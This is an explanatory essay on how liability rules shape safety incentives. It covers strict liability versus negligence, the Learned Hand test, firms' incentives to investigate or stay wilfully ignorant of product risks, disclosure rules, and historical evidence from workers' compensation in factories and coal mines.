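# Liability rules, safety incentives and wilful ignorance of risks

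## What liability is and how it is meant to make people careful

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. When a car hits a pedestrian, a factory pollutes a neighbour's well or a drug injures a patient, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) determines whether the driver, factory owner or drug maker must pay the victim money, known as damages. Liability is meant to compensate victims and also to deter harm, because people who expect to pay for the accidents they cause have a reason to prevent them.

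Making people pay for harm could make them more careful, but it could also discourage them from looking for dangers. A company that pays for every injury gains by finding a danger early and fixing it. But if the company pays only when it knew about the danger, or pays more when it knew, an internal safety study can become evidence against it, so managers may prefer not to run one.

Whether liability makes people more careful matters because it is an expensive way to compensate victims. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2008) cites estimates that lawyers, courts and litigants' time cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. Shavell argues that if there were no need to give people a reason to reduce risk, society would do best to drop liability and rely on insurance.

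### The two rules and the Learned Hand test

Economists call the person or firm that causes a harm the injurer. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable person would have. Negligence is the usual rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

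Under negligence, liability depends largely on what counts as reasonable care. The best-known answer comes from a court case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor while a tug was shifting barges nearby. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in its hull, and it sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose. The court had to decide whether the owner was careless to leave the barge unattended.

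In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, the appeals judge Learned Hand (1947) said that a barge owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if B < P × L, meaning that the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Hand put no figures into the formula. The court held that in a crowded wartime harbour, with short January days, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American tort law, lists the same factors in the passage that opens *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open casebook on H2O.

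For example, a machine beside a public path might have a 2% chance each year of causing a passer-by a $10,000 injury. The expected harm is 2% of $10,000, or $200 a year. A guard that costs $40 a year would cut the chance to 1% and prevent $100 of expected harm, so the test requires the firm to fit it. A second guard that costs $70 a year would cut the chance from 1% to 0.5% and prevent only $50 of expected harm, so the firm may leave it off.

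The two guards together cost $110 and prevent $150 of expected harm. A court that compared having both guards with having none would mistakenly require both, even though the second guard costs $20 more than it saves. The court should instead compare the cost of each precaution with the additional harm it prevents.

### Why both rules lead to the same care

One might expect strict liability to make firms more careful, since it makes them pay more often. In the simplest case it doesn't. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, sets out a model in which courts cost nothing to run, observe care correctly and set the standard of care at the right level. Applied to the machine, the model gives these yearly costs:

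| Guards | Cost of guards | Expected harm that remains | Firm's expected cost, strict liability | Firm's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| One | $40 | $100 | $140 | $40 |
| Two | $110 | $50 | $160 | $110 |

Under strict liability, the firm pays for its guards and for every injury. Its costs are therefore the same as society's, and it picks the cheapest option, one guard. Under negligence, the firm pays for injuries only if it has fewer guards than the standard requires. With no guard, it faces the full $200. With one, it meets the standard and pays only the $40. A second guard would add to its costs without reducing its liability, so it again picks one.

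The firm bears the remaining $100 under strict liability, while the passers-by bear it under negligence. To apply strict liability, a court needs to know the harm and who caused it. To apply negligence, it must also work out how much care was right and how much the firm took, and evidence on both is often in the firm's own files.

### How much to produce

The example so far has assumed that the firm owns one machine. Shavell's main contribution in 1980 was to distinguish the care level (how carefully someone does something) from the activity level (how much of it they do, such as how many machines a firm runs). Negligence rules control the care level but mostly not the activity level.

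Suppose the firm can run up to four machines. Before the cost of guards and injuries, the first earns $300 a year, the second $180, the third $90 and the fourth $30. Under negligence, a machine with one guard costs the firm $40, so it runs three. But the third machine also causes passers-by $100 of expected harm, so its total cost is $140, which is $50 more than it earns. Under strict liability the firm bears the full $140 for each machine, so it runs only two.

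In Shavell's examples, a careful driver under a negligence rule will take the car out on a whim, because the extra risk to pedestrians costs the driver nothing. Careful taxi firms under the same rule will set fares that leave out the cost of the injuries they still cause, so people will take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares would rise by the expected cost of those injuries, and demand would fall.

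Shavell suggests that courts leave the amount of activity out of the standard of reasonable care because they are poorly placed to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. The same weakness affects anything else courts leave out of the standard, including research into safer technology.

This is the main economic argument for strict liability, but American law follows it only in part. Shavell (2018) explains in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts generally impose strict liability only if an activity is uncommon and is highly dangerous even when done with reasonable care. The requirement of danger fits the argument, since negligence does not cover the harm that remains after due care. The requirement that the activity be uncommon does not obviously fit, and Shavell calls it a serious policy mistake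 because it exempts every common activity, however dangerous.

The argument is weaker when the victims are the firm's customers. If diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, dirty restaurants would lose business and liability would add nothing. If diners knew only the average risk, a restaurant that cleaned its kitchen could not charge more, so without liability none would bother. Either strict liability or negligence would make restaurants take proper care. But if diners also misjudge the average risk, only strict liability gets them to buy the right number of meals, because the price then includes the cost of the harm, whatever diners believe about the risk.

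### Victims can be careless too

The passers-by in the example do nothing to protect themselves, but real victims often can. A victim who expects full compensation has less reason to take care, though still some, because money does not make up for a lost leg. In the barge case, Hand was weighing the care taken by a victim, the owner of the *Anna C*, who ended up bearing a third of the loss from the sinking.

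Courts treat careless victims in two main ways. Contributory negligence bars them from collecting anything, while comparative negligence, now the more familiar approach in American product cases, only reduces their award. *Liability Rules in Principle*, an explanatory chapter on tort law, reports that in 1996 about 16% of awards in tort trials in the 75 largest US counties were reduced because of the victim's carelessness, by 43% on average.

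Such defences restore victims' care but not their activity level. A court can expect a cyclist to wear a helmet, but it will not consider how often the cyclist rides. Shavell proved that no liability rule can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity. Each would have to bear the whole loss from accidents, which is impossible when the rule only moves money from one to the other. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity matters more. With explosives, it is clearly the injurer's, since the neighbours are only going about their lives, but with cars and pedestrians the answer is less clear.

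### What weakens deterrence

The model also assumes that every injurer who should pay does pay. In practice injurers often don't, and the simplest reason is that victims do not sue. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a longer survey with the same title as the 2008 article, gives an example in which a $100 harm is certain unless the injurer spends $1, which cuts the chance to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, more than the $100 they could win, so they don't sue. The injurer therefore doesn't spend the $1, and the harm happens. If victims could somehow commit to suing, the total expected cost, including lawsuits, would be $4 instead of $100.

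Courts also make mistakes, and these can lead firms to take more care rather than less. If a court wrongly required both guards on the machine, the firm would fit both, since $110 is less than the $140 it would pay with one guard and full liability. Firms that cannot predict the standard tend to take extra care for the same reason. If the second guard cost $120, though, fitting both would cost $160, so the firm would save money by fitting only one, being found negligent and paying for the injuries.

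Liability insurance shifts the cost of damages from the firm to its insurer. If the insurer can check whether a machine has safety guards and charges a lower premium when it does, the firm still has a financial reason to install them. If the insurer can't check, full cover would remove that reason, so insurers then usually leave part of the loss with the firm.

Finally, some injurers are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay for the harm they might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986), the standard analysis, explains that a firm cannot lose more than it owns, so it treats a harm far larger than its assets as if it were no larger than them, and takes too little care. Under negligence, the problem begins at a lower level of assets than under strict liability, because a firm can avoid liability altogether by meeting the standard of care. Che and Spier illustrate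 the problem with New York City in the 1990s, where taxi and livery-car accidents rose by 41% and many victims, often bystanders, won awards that they could not collect. This does not show that the injurers' lack of assets caused the rise in accidents.

Courts can award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. On the economic view, these should make up for injurers who escape liability. If only one in four victims traces the harm to the firm, total damages of four times the harm make the firm's expected payment equal to the harm it causes. Shavell would therefore impose punitive damages on a company that dumps toxic waste at night, but not on one that causes harm in plain view. In practice, courts usually reserve them for knowing or reckless conduct, so the amount a defendant pays depends on its state of mind.

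### What the defendant knew

Criminal law has the most exact vocabulary for states of mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute adopted in 1962, ranks four of them from lowest to highest. Negligence means that the person should have been aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Recklessness means consciously disregarding such a risk. Knowledge, for a harmful result, means being aware that the result is practically certain. Purpose, or intent, means wanting the harm. A knowledge requirement is a rule that makes liability, or heavier liability, depend on what the defendant knew or intended. Criminal lawyers call the required state of mind *mens rea*.

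Justice Brett Kavanaugh (2021), in *Borden v. United States*, describes someone who drives through a neighbourhood at 80 miles an hour and paralyses a child. The driver was reckless because they knew the risk and took it anyway, though they neither wanted to hit the child nor knew that they were practically certain to. A driver who aimed at the child would have acted intentionally, and one who never noticed the speed limit, but should have, might be only negligent.

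Kavanaugh was dissenting in a case about whether reckless assaults count towards a 15-year minimum sentence for repeat violent offenders. The Court held that they do not. The dissent argues that recklessness and knowledge differ only in degree, since both involve awareness of a risk. Recklessness and negligence differ in more than degree, because a person who is unaware of a risk cannot consciously disregard it. Someone who has managed never to learn of a danger may therefore count only as negligent, the least serious of the three.

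The law partly closes this gap. Civil courts often treat people as if they knew what they should have known, which is called constructive knowledge. In criminal courts, the doctrine of wilful blindness counts some wilful ignorance (choosing not to find out a fact because knowing it would have unwelcome consequences) as knowledge.

One reason to make liability depend on knowledge, despite this problem, is that people who fear punishment for honest mistakes may also give up useful and lawful conduct. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening Facebook messages, the US Supreme Court required proof of at least recklessness because speakers unsure of where the line falls would otherwise keep quiet. The Court accepted that this requirement would let some dangerous speakers escape punishment. The ruling concerned free speech, but defenders of knowledge requirements for businesses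 can make a similar argument about useful products.

### What the victim has to prove

Even a victim who can show carelessness must usually also prove that the defendant's product or conduct caused the injury. To meet this burden of proving causation, the victim must traditionally show a probability above 50%. Suppose a factory's pollution causes four of every ten cases of a cancer nearby and other sources cause six. No patient can show more than a 40% chance that the factory was responsible, so the factory pays nobody. If it caused six in ten, it would pay all ten patients. Some courts have made defendants pay in proportion to the probability, here 40% of each patient's loss, so that the total payment matches the harm they caused. But a court can do this only if someone has measured the factory's share of the cases.

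Much of the evidence about what caused the harm, and what the defendant knew, is in company records. In American lawsuits, victims can demand many of these records before trial through a process called discovery. The main exception is legal privilege, which lets a company withhold certain communications with its lawyers and work prepared for litigation. Privilege protects the communication but not the facts in it. A company can withhold a letter asking its lawyer about a cracked valve, but an engineer who saw the valve must still say under oath, when asked, whether it was cracked.

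## When it pays to find out about a risk

The firm with the machine beside the path already knew its risk and only had to decide how many guards to fit. Many other firms would have to spend money to learn how dangerous their products are, for example by paying engineers to study how a new product might fail. Whether they do so depends partly on the damages they would owe if they never investigated.

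Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, compared strict liability with several versions of negligence, which differ in how courts treat an injurer who never investigated. In a simple example, a firm's product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous product causes $1,000 of expected harm, and a safe one causes none. A $30 test shows for certain whether the product is dangerous, and a $300 fix makes a dangerous product completely safe.

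Without the test, the fix isn't worth buying, because it would cost $300 to prevent an average of $100 of harm. The firm would sell the product as it is, at an average cost to society of $100. With the test, society pays $30 every time and another $300 in one case out of ten, for an average of $60. The firm should therefore test, and testing would be worthwhile at any price below $70.

### What the firm does under each rule

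Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger. Its costs are the same as society's, $100 without the test and $60 with it, so it tests.

If courts instead apply negligence and judge the firm by what it actually knew, a firm that did not test knew only that there was a 10% chance of danger. Learned Hand's reasoning did not require it to spend $300 to prevent $100 of expected harm, so it was careful enough and owes nothing. A firm that tested and found the danger must pay for the fix, since $300 now prevents $1,000 of harm. The firm does not test, because testing and any fix would cost it $60 on average and not testing costs it nothing. Its customers bear the $100 of expected harm.

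Making the test cheaper would not lead the firm to run it. Even if the test were free, the firm would expect to spend $30 on fixes it could otherwise have skipped, so it would pay up to $30 not to learn the result.

Courts can avoid this by judging the firm on what it should have known. They would first ask whether a reasonable firm would have tested, which it would here because a $30 test saves $70. They would then treat the firm as if it knew what the test would have shown, which is called constructive knowledge. A firm that sold a dangerous product untested would pay the full $1,000, or $100 on average. Testing and fixing the product would cost $60 and leave the firm owing nothing, so it would test.

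| Rule | Firm's average cost without the test | Firm's average cost with the test | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 | $60 | Tests |
| Negligence, judged on actual knowledge | $0 | $60 | Does not test |
| Negligence, judged on what the firm should have known | $100 | $60 | Tests |

As Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014) summarise them in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, Shavell's general results follow the same pattern. Strict liability leads injurers to investigate as much as they should. A negligence rule does too, if courts treat a failure to investigate as careless in itself, or if they expect the care that an injurer would have taken after a worthwhile investigation. If courts consider only what the injurer actually knew, the incentive to investigate is too weak.

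Ignorance saves the firm money in the example only because the danger is unlikely. If the chance of danger were 40%, the expected harm from an untested product would be $400, and even an ignorant firm would have to buy the $300 fix to count as careful. Testing first would cost an average of $150 ($30 for the test plus 40% of $300), because the firm would fix only the dangerous products. It would therefore test under all three rules. With these numbers, ignorance stops saving money when the chance of danger reaches 30%. Judging firms by what they actually know therefore discourages them from checking for dangers that seem too unlikely to justify a fix, even when checking would be cheap.

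Courts can also push firms to test too much. Suppose that the test costs $60 and that the fix removes only 70% of the harm, leaving $300 of harm. Testing then costs society $120 on average: $60 for the test, $30 for fixes and $30 for the remaining harm. Not testing still costs $100, so the firm should not test. But a court judging in hindsight may see that the firm could have made a dangerous product safer for $300 and find it negligent, without asking whether the test was worth its cost. The firm would then expect to pay $100 if it didn't test. If it tested and bought the fix when needed, it would meet the standard, owe nothing for the remaining harm and spend only $90 on average. So it tests, and society loses $20 on average.

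The excess arises because the negligent firm pays even for harm the fix would not have prevented. If it owed only the $700 of harm that the fix would have prevented, it would expect to pay $70 for not testing. That is less than $90, so it would rightly skip the test.

To judge a firm on what it should have known, a court has to work out what a test would have cost, how likely the danger looked beforehand and what the test would have found. This may be hard when nobody ran one. The court must also be able to tell whether the firm looked for the danger. Shavell gives the example of a driver's glances in the rear-view mirror, which affect safety but which a court can't readily observe and so can't demand. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to answer any of these questions.

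### When victims cannot prove the cause

Strict liability has this advantage only if the firm actually pays for the harm. If half of the victims can prove that the product injured them, an untested product costs the firm an average of $50 instead of $100. Testing still costs $60, so the firm does not test. With these numbers, strict liability leads the firm to test only if more than 60% of victims can prove the cause.

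A firm that already knew about the danger would buy the $300 fix if half of its victims could prove their case, because it would expect to pay $500 if it left the product alone. It would leave the danger in place only if fewer than 30% could prove their case. Between 30% and 60%, the firm would fix a danger it already knew about but would not pay to look for one.

Double damages would bring the expected cost of ignorance back to $100, but a court would have to know that half of the victims go uncompensated. Often nobody has measured that share in the cases where proof is hardest, such as illnesses that chemicals may have caused.

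### When knowledge raises the damages

Extra damages can also make matters worse, because courts usually reserve them for knowing or reckless defendants. In the earlier example with the $30 test, if the fix again removes only 70% of the harm, testing costs society $90 on average ($30 for the test, $30 for fixes and $30 for the remaining harm), while not testing costs $100. Under ordinary strict liability the firm bears these same costs, so it tests.

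If courts triple the damages for harm that the firm knew about, the remaining harm costs the firm $90 on average instead of $30, which raises the total cost of testing to $150. Ignorance still costs $100, so the firm does not test. Any multiplier above one and a third makes ignorance cheaper than testing.

The result depends on what triggers the extra damages. If courts tripled damages only for firms that found a danger and did nothing, a firm that bought the fix would pay the ordinary $90 and would still have reason to test. It would also test if courts tripled damages for everyone, since ignorance would then cost $300 and testing $150. The extra damages discourage testing when they fall on firms that tested, did what they reasonably could and kept selling a product they knew would still hurt some people. Such a firm hasn't obviously disregarded the danger, and a careful court might not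 punish it, but a manager deciding whether to order the test has to guess how a jury would interpret the report years later.

### Insurance and the fear of being a bad risk

So far, the firm has cared only about its average cost. A doctor or the owner of a small factory may also worry about a large loss and buy liability insurance to cover it. Insurance can make them less willing to find out about a risk, even when the insurer charges a fair price.

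Under strict liability with the original complete fix, a fully insured firm that does not test pays a premium of $100 and faces no further costs. If it tests, it will spend $30 if the product is safe and $330 if it isn't. The average is only $60, but the firm has replaced a certain cost with an uncertain one. It can't insure against a bad result after the test, because by then the result is known. If the fix were only partial, a bad result would also mean paying a premium of $300 for the remaining harm.

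Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk, the risk of learning that one belongs in the expensive class. An owner who would pay more than $40 to avoid it will choose to stay ignorant. Bajtelsmit and Thistle prove that under strict liability without insurance, even a cautious injurer gains from free information about how severe its accidents would be. When fair insurance is available, however, the same information can make the injurer worse off.

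They do not treat this as a failure of strict liability. They count the owner's worry as a real harm, and victims receive full compensation either way, so they conclude that an owner who declines the test is also making the right choice for society. That conclusion depends on the money fully making up for the injury, which is doubtful for a lost leg. The effect should also be weaker for a large company whose shareholders invest in many firms, since no single bad result would matter much to them.

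A better insurance policy can remove the problem. Bajtelsmit and Thistle propose one in which every firm pays the same premium, and a firm that tests and finds a danger gets a rebate for the extra care it needs. In the example, the firm would pay $30 for the test and $30 for the policy, and the insurer would pay for any fix, so the firm would pay $60 whatever the result. The insurer must be able to check that the firm tested and made the fix, which is hard when the test is a study in the firm's own laboratory.

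How insurers write their policies matters because many defendants never pay damages themselves. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which non-executive directors of American companies paid anything out of their own pockets. Research on medical malpractice likewise found that doctors rarely do.

### Why compulsory disclosure can discourage testing

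Lawmakers often order firms to publish what they know about hidden dangers. American drug regulators, for instance, require written reports of serious and unexpected side effects in trials of new drugs. Such rules help buyers when firms already know about a danger, but a firm that must publish bad results has less reason to look for them.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how harmful their products are. Buyers cannot see whether a firm has done so, and Polinsky and Shavell first assume that nobody is liable for harm. When disclosure is voluntary, firms announce good results and keep quiet about bad ones. Silence makes buyers only somewhat suspicious, because some silent firms never tested their products, and a firm with a bad result can pass for one of them.

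In the running example, suppose that buyers would pay $2,000 for the product if they knew it was safe, that they bear any harm themselves, and that no fix exists. They will pay $1,900 for an untested product. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that tests will get $2,000 nine times out of ten and $1,000 the other time. The average is still $1,900, so the $30 test is wasted money. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm collects the extra $100 after a good result and says nothing after a bad one, so the test earns it at least $90 on average.

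In the full model, buyers differ in how much they value the product, so the firm gains from testing even when disclosure is compulsory. It always gains less than under voluntary disclosure, partly because it can no longer hide bad news. Staying ignorant also costs the firm less, since buyers no longer suspect a silent firm of hiding bad news, and this further reduces the gain from testing. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm's gain from testing under compulsory disclosure is exactly half of society's gain.

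Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either voluntary or compulsory disclosure can be better. Buyers get more good news under voluntary disclosure and can then safely buy products they would have avoided, while compulsory disclosure gives them the bad news that exists. Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for telling which effect is larger.

In their model, firms choose their precautions before learning the risk, so the information can improve only what people buy. If the firm can fix the product afterwards, compulsory disclosure looks much better. Suppose the $300 fix is available again in the example. A firm that must disclose can spend an average of $60 on testing and fixing and always sell at $2,000, which is better than selling untested at $1,900. Under voluntary disclosure the firm would also test, but after a bad result it would do better not to disclose it and to leave the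 product unfixed, as long as buyers still paid more than $1,700 for a product with no published result. Voluntary disclosure can therefore lead to more testing but fewer repairs.

Liability changes the result only if it is strict. Under negligence, firms take the required care in manufacturing and so owe nothing. Buyers still bear the harm, so the problem is unchanged. (Polinsky and Shavell leave aside negligence in failing to disclose.) Under strict liability, buyers know that they will be compensated, so they don't mind what a test shows, and firms have nothing to gain by hiding what it shows. Firms still gain from testing because they learn what they will have to pay and can set their prices accordingly.

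This holds only if compensation is complete. When it isn't, buyers care about safety again, as Daughety and Reinganum (2010) point out in their survey of the theory, *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*. Buyers also want to know about risks they can reduce, for example by taking a drug with meals. Polinsky and Shavell argue that in that case a strictly liable firm will want to publish even bad results, provided that careless buyers lose their right to compensation.

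A government could avoid this problem by ordering firms to run the right tests and publish the results. Regulators do some of this, but they rarely know enough to do it well. Polinsky and Shavell mention American rules that require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flames but not for poisonous smoke.

### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

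In all these cases, a test existed and the firm could choose whether to use it. Sometimes no test exists when the firm sells the product, and the danger is discovered years later. European Union law has long offered producers a development-risk defence, which protects a firm from strict liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the science of the time.

The argument for the defence is that liability cannot make a firm guard against a danger it has no means of finding. As Bajtelsmit and Thistle note, information helps to prevent accidents only if people have it before they make their decisions. A firm that could not even guess at the danger also could not have allowed for it in its prices or bought the right amount of insurance. The prospect of large, unpredictable bills might keep useful products off the market.

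This argument takes the state of science as given, but firms help to determine it. Suppose that no test for the product exists yet, and that research costing $25 for each product sold would make the $30 test possible. With the research, the test and the fixes, the average cost to society would be $85, against $100 without them. A strictly liable firm with no defence would do the research. A firm with the defence pays nothing as long as the test does not exist. Once the test exists, the firm loses its protection and has to spend $60 on testing and fixing, on top of what it spent on the research, so it would rather the research never happened. Although the defence stops firms from gaining by not testing a particular product, they can still gain by not researching a whole type of danger.

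How much this matters depends on who else does research. A firm cannot use the defence just by avoiding its own tests, because the defence fails if a university or rival has already published a method that would have revealed the risk. In that respect, the defence is much narrower than a rule based only on what the defendant knew. It is most open to abuse where a few companies employ most of the people who understand a technology, because a risk those companies choose not to study may remain unknown to everyone.

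Abolishing the defence would not always produce the research either. A discovery about one firm's product often applies to its competitors' products too. If the research cost more than any one firm would save, but less than they would all save together, each might wait for another to pay for it. Public funding or a shared industry programme would then do more than liability to get the research done.

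### The economic case for requiring knowledge

Jeffrey Parker made the economic case for rules that depend on knowledge in a 1993 article on *mens rea*, although the evidence so far makes such rules look like a mistake. Parameswaran (2021) summarises his argument in *An Economic Analysis of Criminal Intent and Willful Blindness*. Criminal penalties are often much larger than the harm, partly because the authorities catch only some offenders. Parker argued that if such penalties also fell on people who did not know they were doing harm, law-abiding people would spend too much on checking or give up useful activities altogether.

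Suppose the test costs $200 instead of $30. Testing and fixing now cost an average of $230 to prevent an average of $100 of harm, so the firm should sell the product untested. The authorities catch one seller of dangerous products in five and fine each one $5,000, so that the average fine equals the $1,000 of harm a dangerous product does. A prominent firm that is sure of being caught faces an expected fine of $500 if it does not test, so it will spend the $230 on testing and fixing. If it earns only $200 on the product, it will stop selling it, even though the product is worth more than the harm it does. With a knowledge requirement, the firm could sell the product untested, as it should, without risking the fine.

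Parker's argument is strongest when testing is expensive and the penalty far exceeds the harm. It is much weaker when the firm must pay only for the harm it causes. The firm would then expect to pay $100 without the test, and it would neither waste money on testing nor abandon the product. With the original $30 test, the knowledge requirement makes the outcome worse, because it frees the firm from a penalty that would have led it to run a worthwhile test.

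Hamdani (2007), in *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, adds that people often have other reasons to inform themselves. If they would lose enough by staying ignorant, they will look into the facts even when the law gives them a reason not to. A manufacturer may need the test anyway to keep its production line running or to satisfy a large customer. Strict liability is therefore most useful where offenders lose almost nothing by staying ignorant.

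Parameswaran built a model to weigh these effects against each other. The people in it have different beliefs about how likely harm is and how likely they are to be caught. If they can't investigate, a recklessness standard leads almost all of them to act as they should. Strict liability does worse, because it scares off people who expect to be caught and fails to deter those who don't. If they can investigate, a recklessness standard alone gives them too little reason to do so. Strict liability doesn't solve this unless information is cheap and very accurate, because it makes some people investigate too much and others too little.

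In the model, recklessness works best when combined with the doctrine of wilful blindness. Under this doctrine, a court treats a person who chose not to investigate as if they had investigated and received bad news. People then have nearly the right incentives both to investigate and to act on what they learn. Constructive knowledge had the same effect in the testing example. But in the main version of the model, which appears in an unfinished draft, Parameswaran assumes that the court can see exactly what the defendant believed. Real courts have to infer this, often without the records they need because a wilfully ignorant defendant took care not to create them.

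Parameswaran also finds that strict liability can be the better rule when punishment itself benefits society, for example because fines reduce the need for taxes. This is consistent with the *Model Penal Code*, which would confine strict liability to minor offences punishable by no more than a fine.

### What lawsuits reveal to everyone else

Others besides firms and courts can use information about risk. In the 1990s, when several countries were considering reforms to medical malpractice law, some doctors' organisations asked to replace negligence with strict liability, under which patients would win more often.

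Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, argue that a doctor may prefer strict liability to negligence, even if it means losing more cases, because the trials reveal less about the doctor's competence. In a negligence case, lawyers examine whether the doctor could have avoided the injury and how their work compares with that of other doctors. Future patients and employers learn from a verdict against the doctor that the work fell below the standard of the profession. In a strict liability case, the main question is whether the treatment caused the injury, so they learn little about how good the doctor is. Insurance pays the damages but cannot restore the doctor's reputation.

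Jacob and Shapira conclude that a negligence rule has a benefit that the standard economic comparison with strict liability leaves out. The comparison counts the extra evidence in negligence cases as a cost, but they argue that customers can use this evidence to avoid careless firms. Negligence then reduces those firms' activity after all, by lowering demand. For the same reason, they oppose secret settlements and suggest negligence rather than strict liability for accidents involving self-driving cars.

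Bad publicity could lead the firm in the testing example to test even where courts judge it only on what it actually knew. Not testing saves the firm $60, and the product is dangerous one time in ten. If customers would hear about an untested product that proved dangerous, the firm will test if it expects to lose more than $600 of future business when that happens. But if customers would be more outraged by a firm that knew of a danger than by one that never looked, publicity gives the firm another reason not to test.

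Fluet and Mungan (2025), in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*, show that outsiders learn more from a finding of fault than from a finding of strict liability only when the evidence about the defendant's conduct is informative enough. Poor evidence makes findings of fault less reliable, and customers may then avoid a careful firm that was wrongly found at fault. Fluet and Mungan also find that concern for reputation weakens the case for strict liability where courts hold most defendants not liable, which they take to be the usual situation.

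## Workplaces, hospitals and small aircraft: did accidents change when liability changed?

It is hard to test whether people take more care when they have to pay for accidents, because nobody can run the same country twice under different rules. Researchers instead look for a change in the law that affected some people and not others, and compare how accident rates changed in the two groups.

Economists have closely studied three changes to American liability law. In the 1910s most states made employers pay for workplace injuries whether or not they were at fault. Later, many states limited what injured patients could win from doctors and hospitals. In 1994 Congress freed the makers of small aircraft from most claims over old planes. If liability prevents accidents, accidents should have fallen after the first change, which raised liability, and risen after the other two, which lowered it.

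### Factories and coal mines

In 1900 an American worker hurt by a machine had to sue the employer for negligence. The employer could avoid paying anything by showing that the worker had accepted the danger by taking the job, that a fellow worker had caused the accident, or that the worker's own carelessness had contributed to it. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) estimates that the family of a worker killed on the job received about half a year's earnings on average, counting the many families who got nothing.

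Some states first passed employers' liability laws, which weakened the three defences but still required the worker to prove fault. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which made employers pay for almost every injury at work, however careful they had been. This was a form of strict liability, but with fixed payments of at most two-thirds of lost wages instead of full damages. In most states a death now cost the employer or its insurer between two and eight years of the worker's earnings. Across all injuries, the new system was 1.7 to 4 times as generous as the old one.

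In the simplest economic model, strict liability and negligence lead to the same level of care. That result depends on careless employers paying under negligence, and before 1911 they often didn't. The reform therefore made accidents more expensive for employers and gave them a reason to prevent more.

James Chelius looked for this effect in 1976, using death certificates from 26 states for the years 1900 to 1940. Chelius counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87% of which happened at work, and divided them by the size of each state's labour force. Each state's death rate was then compared with the national rate for the same year, to remove national trends such as better medical care. Chelius also allowed for state safety rules, which Chelius's *The Control of Industrial Accidents* traces back to an 1877 Massachusetts law on guarding factory belts and gears. Machinery deaths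 fell both where states weakened employers' defences and where they adopted workers' compensation.

The main weakness is that the death rate is based on a state's labour force, which is a poor measure of how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. If farm hands moved into factories, deaths per worker would rise even though no machine had become more dangerous. Fishback and Kantor think this error may be large enough to hide the real changes in risk. When Buffum reanalysed the same deaths in 1992 with more control variables, Chelius's method still showed the fall in the death rate, but other methods showed a smaller fall that could have been due to chance. Buffum did find that railway accidents fell after a federal law of 1906 limited two of the defences for interstate railways.

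In coal mining, death rates rose when liability changed. Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, strikes, cutting machines and the number of days the mines were open. In the 1987 version of the study, death rates were 17% higher under employers' liability laws and 20% to 23% higher under workers' compensation laws that set up a state insurance fund. Workers' compensation laws without such a fund had a smaller effect that could have been chance. In a 1992 version, the increases were 20% for employers' liability laws and 28% for workers' compensation. An increase of 20% meant one more death for every 965 men working an average year in the mines. In a separate sample, Buffum also found increases of 25% and 19%.

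These figures are more reliable than those for machinery because federal agencies collected deaths and working hours for coal mines specifically. Mines may have reported deaths more fully after the reforms, which could explain part of the rise, though deaths are hard to hide. Fishback is not a neutral judge between the coal study and Chelius's, but the criticism of Chelius's death rate holds regardless of who makes it.

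### Why the same law had opposite effects

Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents, and at what cost. Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner who loaded one more car before propping up the roof earned more but risked a roof fall. Under negligence rules, a miner hurt this way would probably have got little or nothing, because the employer could blame the miner's carelessness. Workers' compensation paid anyway, so a miner who took the risk and was hurt lost less money. Economists call it moral hazard when people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

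Compensation could lead miners to take potentially fatal risks because only one roof fall or similar accident in every 50 to 100 was fatal. A miner who hurried was mostly risking bruises and broken limbs, for which compensation helped.

The mine owners had more reason than before to prevent accidents. Insurers and state funds inspected mines or reviewed their accident records, and charged safer mines less. Owners responded with first-aid teams and safety training. But they could do little about roof falls, because the miners worked alone in remote rooms where the rock kept changing, and a foreman could spend a whole day walking between 60 of them. The owners paid the claims rather than hire enough foremen to prevent the falls, which would apparently have cost more.

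A factory foreman could speak to 60 workers in two hours or watch them all from a catwalk. Manufacturers found that guards for hands and feet prevented many accidents around blades and gears. It makes sense that in factories, extra care by employers outweighed any carelessness by workers, while the reverse happened in coal mining.

Factories discovered such guards after the law changed, which also fits the argument that firms have a reason to study accidents if they must pay for every one. None of these researchers measured how much employers investigated accidents, so this remains a plausible reading of the evidence.

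Employers with insurance gained from preventing accidents only if their premiums fell as a result. Insurers can arrange this by basing premiums on past accidents, which is called experience rating. In the early decades they did this well for whole industries but only roughly for individual firms.

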